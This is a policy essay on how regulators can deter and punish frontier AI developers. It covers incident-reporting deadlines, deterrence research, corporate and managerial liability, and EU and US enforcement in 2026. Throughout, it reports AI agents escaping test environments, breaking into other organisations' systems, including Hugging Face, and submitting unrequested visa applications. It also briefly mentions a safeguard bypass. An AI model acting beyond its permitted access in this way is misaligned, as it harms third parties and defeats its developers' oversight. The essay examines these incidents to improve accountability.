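- The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

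OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed a 72-hour deadline, even if OpenAI learned of the incident on the last day of August. Whether it would have met a 15-day deadline depends on the date OpenAI learned of the incident. But these laws require reports to the state or the Commission, so they would not necessarily have made OpenAI tell the affected organisation, which is the one that can repair its systems.

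California's definition is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control over a model, harm from catastrophic risks, theft of model weights that leads to injury, and certain cases where a model deceives its own developer. A break-in that hurts nobody or 20 unwanted visa applications could easily fall outside it. A threshold is reasonable in that processing trivial reports is expensive. But near misses are useful because nobody has been hurt yet, so it would make sense to keep the duty to report serious harm and add a confidential channel for near misses, with little or no penalty.

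The penalties may be too small as well. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine for hiding an incident is at most $200,000, less than the cost of the search in the earlier example. The EU can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks earlier.

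The American deadlines weaken the incentive to look for incidents, because they start only when the developer discovers one. A developer that never searches its logs is therefore never late. A law could require developers to search at fixed intervals, say every 30 days, and start the deadline on the day when a competent search would have found the incident. Under such a rule, the developer would have been expected to discover the visa application from May in June.

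## How companies differ from individuals as targets of prevention and punishment

The calculations so far treat a company as a single decision-maker that compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected fine. People often don't respond to punishment this way, and a company is made up of many people with different interests.

### Being caught and being punished

More than 250 years ago, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that certain punishment deters crime better than cruel punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin refined the claim in a 2013 review. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of that review, says the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

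In his later chapter *Deterrence*, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Three found that harsher sentences had no detectable effect. Two followed young people past the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. In one of these, young men realised that jail for car theft had become more likely, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less. The third examined longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.

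California's "three strikes" law had a moderate deterrent effect. People who faced 25 years or more for one further serious conviction had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not, though the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided. In an experiment on people who had not paid court fines, the threat of a short spell in jail made many of them pay, because jail was imminent and almost certain if they did not.

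Nagin concludes that adding years to a long sentence achieves little, and that governments should instead make capture more likely. One reason he gives is that people can lose the respect of friends and family when they are arrested, whatever a court decides later. Impatience may be another reason, because people tend to give the distant years of a sentence less weight than the first.

Neither explanation fully applies to a company that pays fines. Doubling a fine doubles its cost to the company, because none of the added penalty falls years in the future, where it would be discounted. The size of the penalty could therefore matter more for companies than for burglars, at least up to the amount the company can pay.

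### Warnings to young offenders and would-be attackers

Police can give a teenager caught shoplifting a warning instead of sending the case to court. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, pooled 19 evaluations of this practice, 13 of them randomised. If half of the young people processed as usual offended again, about 44 per cent of those the police diverted would. The result applies to low-risk offenders with little or no record.

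That is a modest gain, and it often went undetected in single studies. According to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, 8 of the review's 31 comparisons showed a significant fall in offending, 23 showed no evidence of an effect and none showed a rise. Even some of the experiments had selection bias. In New York, officers steered teenagers they considered low-risk towards diversion until the researchers noticed. But the comparisons with the least risk of bias gave a similar average, so selection bias probably doesn't explain the result.

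Diversion follows an offence, so these studies compare a mild response with a formal one and do not test contact before any harm. A British campaign against "booters", websites that take a target offline for a few dollars, is closer to such a test. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

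In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, reasonably assuming that most attackers pick victims in their own country. Both had been rising in 2017. During the advertising campaign, the British trend flattened from a slope of 3.2 to almost zero, while the American one steepened from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped. The timing is striking, though the study had no random assignment, so something else in Britain may have contributed.

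The arrests and court cases in the same study had less consistent effects. Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making users fear punishment. They think new users believed the attacks were harmless and practically legal, and that the adverts corrected this belief.

### What a company has in common with a teenager

Wilson and colleagues discuss several reasons why diversion might work, including that a formal record labels a young person as delinquent, which can change how others treat them, and that the court process can introduce them to worse offenders. Companies fear a record too, but for more commercial reasons. A conviction can exclude a company from government contracts, and customers or good engineers may go elsewhere. A regulator can use that fear before a conviction, but it may disappear afterwards because the company has already lost its reputation.

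A police officer can also take a teenager home and tell a parent what happened. The shame works because the teenager cares about the parent and can return to good standing. A company has no equivalent of a parent, but its managers care what their families and colleagues think of them. This is a reason for a regulator to deal with named managers, as the mine inspectors did when they used one manager's worries to pressure head office.

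Minor offending is common in adolescence and most people grow out of it, so police who do little harm to a first offender can rely largely on that person maturing. But there is no reason to expect a company to become more law-abiding as it gets older. As an AI developer grows, it may run more agents and face more pressure to release products, so regulators have to base leniency on repairs it has already made.

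Companies are also less likely than individuals to be ignorant of the law. A 15-year-old may not know that paying for an attack is a crime, but a frontier developer employs lawyers. It may not know what its model can do, however, and early contact with government testers could correct that, as the adverts corrected beliefs about the law.

Of the factors that deter individuals, the chance of being caught applies best to companies, which cut pollution and injuries after inspections. But governments have to raise that chance differently for AI developers. More police on a street corner make a thief more likely to be seen, but someone would have to read the logs of a developer's private tests to detect a violation there.

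### The deterrence trap

Prison can deter people from offending, and it also protects the public while an offender is inside, but a company cannot be imprisoned. The nearest equivalent is an order that revokes its licence or takes its product off the market, as the export ban on two Anthropic models did for foreign customers in June 2026. Governments rarely issue such orders, so most corporate punishment consists of fines.

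In *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981), the law professor John Coffee explained why fines can be inadequate even when a court may set them as high as it likes. Consider a company that could gain $10 million by breaking a rule, with a 5 per cent chance of detection. The fine has to exceed

$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of being fined for it. Only a fine of more than $200 million would deter the company, and if it is worth $100 million, it cannot pay that much. The largest fine it can pay has an expected cost of $5 million, so breaking the rule is still worth $5 million on average. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. It resembles the problem of the judgment-proof company, but it can arise even when the violation causes no disaster, because the fine has to be large enough to make up for the low chance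 that the company will have to pay it.

If G is the gain, p the chance of detection and W the company's wealth, no fine can deter the company unless

p × W > G.

In the example, the chance of detection has to be above 10 per cent. The likelihood of being caught therefore matters for companies as well as for people, but for a different reason, because once a fine would take everything the company has, only better detection can strengthen the threat.

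The trap is less of a problem for the richest developers. In principle, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything could deter a company worth $500 billion from any violation that would gain it less than $25 billion. Legal limits on fines, such as California's $1 million per violation, cap the penalty far below what such a company could pay.

Very large fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong. To pay them, a company may dismiss staff, and an AI developer may spend less on security. Coffee proposed that companies pay in shares instead. A developer worth $100 billion might have only $5 billion to spare because it spends most of its money on computers. A court that wanted to take $10 billion could order it to issue new shares to a victims' fund until the fund owned a tenth of the company. The existing owners would lose $10 billion, and the business would keep its cash. The method would suit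 companies with high valuations and little spare cash, but it cannot take more than the company is worth, so it doesn't remove the deterrence trap.

### Owners pay and managers decide

A fine that would deter the owners may not deter the manager who makes the decision. Suppose a manager will receive a $2 million bonus if a model ships this quarter, which is possible only if the company skips a safety test. Skipping the test exposes the company to an expected fine of $20 million, but a manager who owns 0.1 per cent of the shares would bear only $20,000 of that loss. The manager may also have left the company before any investigation begins.

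Owners can reduce this problem by tying bonuses to safety or reclaiming them after a violation. AI developers also pay many employees partly in shares, so employees bear more of the loss. But in the example, the manager would have to own 10 per cent of the company before the expected loss matched the bonus, and few employees own close to that much.

Personal penalties can also be too large. A manager who would be punished for an accident but gets little of the profit from a release has reason to delay a model that would do far more good than harm.

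### Scattered knowledge and changing staff

A burglar usually knows all the relevant facts about the crime, but in a company those facts may be spread among several employees. The engineer who built a test may know that it has internet access, while a colleague in security sees unusual traffic and a third employee approves the next test without knowing about either.

American federal law makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule works well if one employee knew what was happening. In 1987 a federal appeals court went further in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The court accepted that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to establish criminal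 intent by combining what different employees knew, since employees who each know one harmless fact have not together decided to break the law.

Treating a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know gives it a reason to connect its teams. It also risks punishing the company for failing to notice something that looks obvious only in hindsight.

A company can lose what it learned from punishment as its staff leave. If a fifth of the employees leave every year, only about a third of those who worked there at the time of a penalty will remain five years later. Promises to a regulator weaken in the same way when the people who made them move to a rival, so the company has to turn a lesson into a written procedure or a technical control to make it last.

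A company can reform in ways that a person can't. It can replace the head of a failing department, separate the team that tests models from the team that sells them, or let an outsider read its internal messages for three years. Court supervision may therefore achieve more with a company than with an individual offender.

### Opponents with money and customers who depend on them

Unlike most individuals, a large company can lobby the legislature to change the law, hire the regulator's best experts and prolong a case until the officials who brought it have left. The imbalance between company and regulator is especially great in frontier AI, because one developer's legal budget could easily exceed CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

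A wealthy defendant can also contest every unclear word of a law in court, so a duty to produce a specific document by a set date is easier to enforce than a duty to act reasonably. However, the more specific duty is also easier to satisfy without making anything safer.

Other people's dependence on a company can also protect it from punishment. A prosecutor may hesitate to seek a developer's conviction if hospitals and government departments use its models every day, because closing the company would harm them as well as its employees. The threat of closure is then not very credible, however serious the violation, unless customers can switch quickly to another supplier. A regulator could prepare for this by requiring important customers to have a replacement ready.

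### Research on deterring corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of whether legal measures reduce offending by companies and their managers. It covered 265 eligible studies, though many reported too little information for their results to be combined. Almost half of the results concerned environmental offences and about a third financial ones.

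Punishment on its own had no consistent effect on companies or individuals. In studies that compared companies at one point in time, the average effect leaned towards deterrence, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the two studies that followed companies over time, the average effect leaned slightly away from deterrence.

Studies of inspections and other regulatory policies gave contradictory results. Among studies of companies, the eight that compared groups found a large deterrent effect, while the 18 that measured correlations found a slight, statistically insignificant tendency toward more offending. Individual managers seemed to respond better to regulatory policies, but that finding rests on two studies of each type. Simpson and colleagues suggest that managers may care about their relationships with regulators, or fear dismissal, while a large company carries on much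 as before.

Combinations of measures did better, with five studies of individuals and six of companies finding a small but statistically significant deterrent effect. For companies the average correlation was about 0.11, so differences in the measures accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in offending.

Simpson and colleagues reasonably call the overall findings inconclusive. Of the 25 averages they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, and only four of those were statistically significant. If no measure worked, chance would produce about one significant result in 25. Studies with weaker designs also tended to find stronger effects, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from other differences between companies.

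Most of the same researchers later wrote *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues 2016), the review that Braithwaite cites in support of his pyramid. It drew on 58 studies and recommended combining consistent inspections with cooperation or education for the industry.

The category of combined measures covers any study whose measures fell into more than one group, so it doesn't show which combination works. The 2014 evidence for combinations also came entirely from comparisons at one point in time, and companies that face several measures may differ from others in ways the studies did not record.

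### Making managers answer personally

Personal liability is meant to deter and punish people whom a fine on their company may not affect. Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after few senior bankers were punished over the financial crisis or the rigging of interest rates. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for each important area of its business, and the regulator approves that person in advance. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

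Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not take them. The regime still deals with part of the problem of scattered knowledge, because a manager cannot easily say that the matter was somebody else's job.

In 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly, and they did not have to show that he wanted the system to fail.

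There have been few such fines, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because regulators have found cases hard to prove. The number of fines doesn't show which explanation is right. The regime also depends on advance approval by a regulator that knows the industry, and the United States has no equivalent for frontier AI.

American directors have a weaker duty. Delaware courts can hold directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they deliberately ignored the system's warnings, but not for bad judgement alone. This rule comes from a line of cases that began in 1996 with Caremark, a healthcare company. It gained some force in 2019, when the state's supreme court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged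 that the board had no process for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI developer's board might face the same argument if nobody told it whether agents stayed inside their test environments.

Some American offences go much further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it or took part in it, although he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

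Companies can shift personal liability to someone less important. Some pharmaceutical executives whom Braithwaite interviewed for a 1984 book said their companies had a "vice president responsible for going to jail", who could expect a comfortable promotion after taking the risk for a while. A rule that attaches liability to a job title therefore has to ensure that the person holding it can stop a release.

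### Suspended charges and Boeing

Prosecutors who want to punish a company without destroying it can use a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a criminal charge but suspend it, usually for about three years, while the company pays penalties and meets conditions such as improving its controls. If the company keeps to the agreement, they drop the charge.

Supporters often point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed around the time of its conviction in 2002, costing thousands of innocent employees their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. But the firm may be a poor guide to how other companies would fare, since an auditor depends on its reputation for honesty more than most businesses do. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

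Boeing's agreement shows how the method can go wrong. Its 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' instruction. False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, which led the agency to leave the system out of its report on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the crash victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about a quarter of one per cent of Boeing's 2018 revenue. Prosecutors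 did not require an independent monitor.

Prosecutors brought only one Boeing employee to trial, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. In 2016 he had written to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about a change to MCAS and that Boeing and the government were using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him.

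Boeing had admitted that its employees committed fraud, but a jury did not convict the one who stood trial. The two outcomes can be reconciled, because a company can settle to end the uncertainty, while a jury must be sure of one person's guilt. But the case shows how scattered knowledge can protect everybody. The pilot who spoke to the regulator could say that he lacked facts the engineers had, and the engineers had not made the statements.

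More senior people lost little money. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive whom the board removed in 2019, left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a claim that he had misled investors. Shareholders also sued the directors under the Caremark rule, alleging that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. After a judge allowed the case to proceed, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

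In January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. In May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, partly because of how the monitor would be chosen. In 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed to drop the case in return for payments and safety spending worth $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he did not agree that doing so served the public interest.

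One case cannot show that convicting Boeing in 2021 would have made it safer. The missing bolts were a manufacturing failure, but the agreement mainly concerned honesty towards regulators, so even a perfect anti-fraud programme might not have prevented the accident. The agreement would also have needed conditions on how Boeing builds aircraft. An agreement with an AI developer could have the same gap if the charge was misleading a government tester and the conditions did not cover how the developer contains its agents.

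### When no employee chose the act

Nobody at Boeing wanted the MCAS flight-control software to crash two 737 MAX aircraft. Prosecutors based their charge against the company on what its employees had told the regulator, because a court can examine what a speaker knew and intended. The prosecutors therefore did not have to decide whether anyone was guilty of what the software did.

AI agents make that question harder to avoid, because an agent may break into a computer when no employee asked it to, expected it to or knew that it was doing so.

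MeriTalk reports that Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy could excuse its developer, and described the government as "the cop on the beat". It is sensible to expect the developer to repair the damage, because it built the agent, chose to run it and is in the best position to prevent a repetition. This also fits a regime aimed at companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers are trying to automate much of their own research, so one model may discover the design for another. The company running the models stays the same even as they change and become hard to tell apart.

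Clayton's principle leaves open what a court would have to find. Crimes that require intent are the hardest case, because American courts usually find a company guilty through an employee who committed the offence, and here there may be no such employee. The Bank of New England approach doesn't help much either, because adding together what several people knew does not produce an intention that none of them had. If an employee did foresee the break-in and ran the agent anyway, prosecutors would have a more ordinary case, provided they could find the messages to prove it.

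Negligence needs no intent, but someone has to identify the careless decision. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to look for it. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains that he divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers:

- the objective that the system should pursue
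- its training
- its deployment, including permissions and safeguards
- the user's instructions
- monitoring and repair once it is running

At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. Being unable to predict the exact act would be no excuse if the general type of failure was known.

The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted during tests show what this could add. The developer set the task, controlled the agent's internet access and was responsible for monitoring it, so most of the layers lead to the same company. Foreseeability is harder to judge, because the applications that came after Anthropic's July disclosure of the earlier break-ins were easier to foresee than the one from May, even though the agent did much the same thing each time. A court would still want to know how quickly the company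 could have changed its tests.

Such facts are hard to get because the developer holds the records. Hilbert suggests presuming that the company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. The Brighter Side of News notes that no general rule of this kind applies to AI lawsuits today. Hilbert also warns that later changes to a system can remove its safeguards.

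British criminal law treats bribery in a similar way. Since 2011 a company has been guilty of an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew. As it stands, the offence would not cover an AI agent, because a person must have paid the bribe. A legislature could write a version for agents that made a developer guilty if its agent entered someone's computer without permission, unless the developer could show adequate containment and monitoring.

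This would make the dispute about what the company did beforehand rather than what the agent "intended". It would not settle which steps are adequate, and the answer will change as agents become more capable. Regulators would have to publish guidance and revise it often, or developers would learn the standard only from the first prosecution.

The British approach to bank managers could be adapted in the same way. A developer would name an executive responsible for keeping agents inside their test environments, with the authority to stop any test. After a break-in, the regulator would ask whether that person had arranged limits on internet access, assigned someone to read the logs, and acted on earlier warnings. The regulator could answer these questions even if no employee chose the break-in. The executive would need protection from dismissal for stopping a profitable project, and the company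 would still have to pay for the damage. Otherwise, naming one person would be an easy way for everyone else to avoid blame.

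## How the European Union and the United States have dealt with frontier developers

In early 2026 European and American officials were cooperating with the largest AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a voluntary European code, and both let American officials test their models. By the end of August the American government had forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models, and the European Commission had sent developers formal demands for information.

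### A year of European duties without fines

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

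In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers could sign to show how they would meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

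The Commission promised some leniency to companies that signed the code. During the first year, it would assume that signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment were acting in good faith. The Commission gave up little by promising this, since it could not fine anyone that year. Its guidelines also warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about them. The Commission was openly offering less attention in return for engagement, an offer the EPA denied making to the companies in its 33/50 programme.

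The AI Office spent the year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with individual developers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and plans to continue them now that it has stronger powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in Europe, calls the supervision of that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

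In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been open (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2026). The same month, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a training-data summary. Four of the five summaries available for review met the Act's standard, and most of the five came from open-source developers. If small research teams can write an adequate summary, the work involved can't explain why the richest developers haven't published one.

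A better explanation is that a summary may help competitors and people suing over copyright. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a missing summary was not always a breach. Still, signing the whole code had not been enough to make OpenAI and Google publish. They lost nothing by waiting, since the first possible fine was months away.

Some cooperation went beyond what the law required. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Mythos had strong hacking abilities, so access could let the agency help Europe prepare its defences, and Anthropic could expect some goodwill. A company that gives officials access they urgently want may still withhold a document that could cause it to lose a lawsuit.

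### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to compel. Four articles of the Act set out what it can do:

- **Article 91:** The Commission can demand documents and information. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
- **Article 92:** The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model.
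- **Article 93:** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding.
- **Article 101:** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure. The limit is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

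The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets officials ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights. Officials can also require the developer to turn off logging that would record what they did, which keeps the tests secret from the developer. CAISI, by contrast, gets only the access that a developer agrees to give.

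The Commission also chooses the experts, which avoids the conflict of interest that auditors face under the White House Accord. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. But frontier AI has few qualified evaluators, and many of them may have worked for a developer within the past year.

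These powers resemble the enforcement pyramid, but the Commission doesn't have to escalate one layer at a time. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if it has preliminary grounds for thinking the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection that gradual escalation is too slow for catastrophic risks.

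A fine takes longer because the Commission first has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

When it sets a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments that the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The article doesn't set a fixed reduction, so a company deciding whether to sign the code has to guess how much signing would lower a fine. If the fine were $1.5 billion, a 10 per cent reduction would be worth $150 million and a 50 per cent reduction $750 million.

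The wording also refers to commitments the developer has made, but does not require that it kept them. Officials will presumably give little credit for broken ones. They have a firmer remedy for commitments made under Article 93, because they can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them. In theory, this lets the Commission do what Scholz's enforcement game requires, which is to forgive a company that reforms and return to punishment if it stops cooperating.

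The AI Office needs enough staff to use its powers. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If officials cannot review developers' answers properly, developers will soon learn that they can give weak ones without penalty.

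### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first letters, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed they had been sent. The 29 August date may come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places her post on the last weekend of the month.

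Companies had to reply to the letters, although the title "Simple request for information" has caused some doubt about this. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider of a model "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not, as Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* shows. The Act also contains a kind of simple request that a company may decline to answer, but Mondaq explains that it applies to certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model, that the AI Office supervises.

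According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or taken part in the informal dialogues. It sent a separate set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release.

The 30 companies that received the AI Office's copyright questions had not published a summary that the law generally requires. The AI Office may have written to them for that reason, or it may have spared other companies as a reward for joining its dialogues. Separating these explanations would require comparing companies without a summary that joined the dialogues with those that did not. Mondaq's description implies that the AI Office wrote only to those that did not. If some companies without a summary did join, engagement spared them a formal demand, at least for a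 time. However, there may have been no such companies, and the Commission has not published a list.

Even a real difference would not necessarily mean less scrutiny. An official who can ask for a missing summary in a meeting does not need to send a formal letter demanding it, and the company still has to answer.

The questions to advanced developers suggest that engagement offers limited protection. Most of these developers had signed the code, yet they received binding demands three weeks after the Commission gained the power to send them. But the Commission would have had reason to question them however cooperative they had been, because their models were the most dangerous and some of those models had just broken into other organisations' computers. It might have treated them more harshly if they had refused to talk for the previous year, but no comparable developer did so, so there is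 no case to compare.

### Questions about the escaped agents

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which describes the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission now used compulsion to obtain the missing information.

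On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, this time about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

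A request for information cannot uncover break-ins that the developer has not noticed. To find those, the Commission would have to make the developer search its logs, or send its own experts to search them.

The Commission also has to show that the Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

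This interpretation would let the Commission act on the Hugging Face attack. But if the rules apply only once a model escapes, they don't oblige a developer to contain an unreleased model beforehand, and a preventive duty would become something close to enforcement after harm. The people who spoke to Bloomberg in December described a different theory, under which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That would keep the duty preventive, because a poor assessment would itself be the breach, whether or not a model later escaped. The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between these readings.

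Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In early December, the Commission had not opened a case under the AI Act against either company or fined either one. Opening a case would not establish a breach, since the Commission can close it without a penalty.

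The Commission moved faster on a different kind of harm, sexual images made with the Grok chatbot that appeared on X. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Any user of the platform could see the images, and the Commission already had full powers under that law. Trade politics may also slow the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine could bring retaliation unrelated to AI safety.

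### The American order against two Anthropic models

The US government gave Anthropic much less warning. At 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, it ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

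Anthropic had strong reasons to obey the order at once, because a person who wilfully breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in how the government uses such controls. It advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer with such a check could keep serving American customers under a similar order.

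The government cited its national-security authorities to justify the order. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, but understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Fortune later reported that officials had worked with the company on security before the models returned.

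An official could defend this as a quick response to a real danger, because anyone who knew the method might have used it while the two sides discussed a repair. Anthropic could answer that it would have repaired the flaw faster if the letter had described it. Banning the company's foreign staff from the models may also have kept some of the people best able to help from doing so. Without knowing how serious the flaw was, outsiders can't say whether a total shutdown was proportionate.

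Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024, but this did not protect it from coercion. The coercion then led to more engagement, through the work on security. The testing agreement may still have been useful, because officials and engineers who already know each other can probably settle a dispute faster. The ban might have lasted longer for a company that had never dealt with CAISI.

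The order cost the company far more than most fines would. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from two models that the government makes it withdraw for 18 days. It loses up to

$50 billion × 0.2 × 18/365 ≈ $490 million,

though some customers will switch to its other models.

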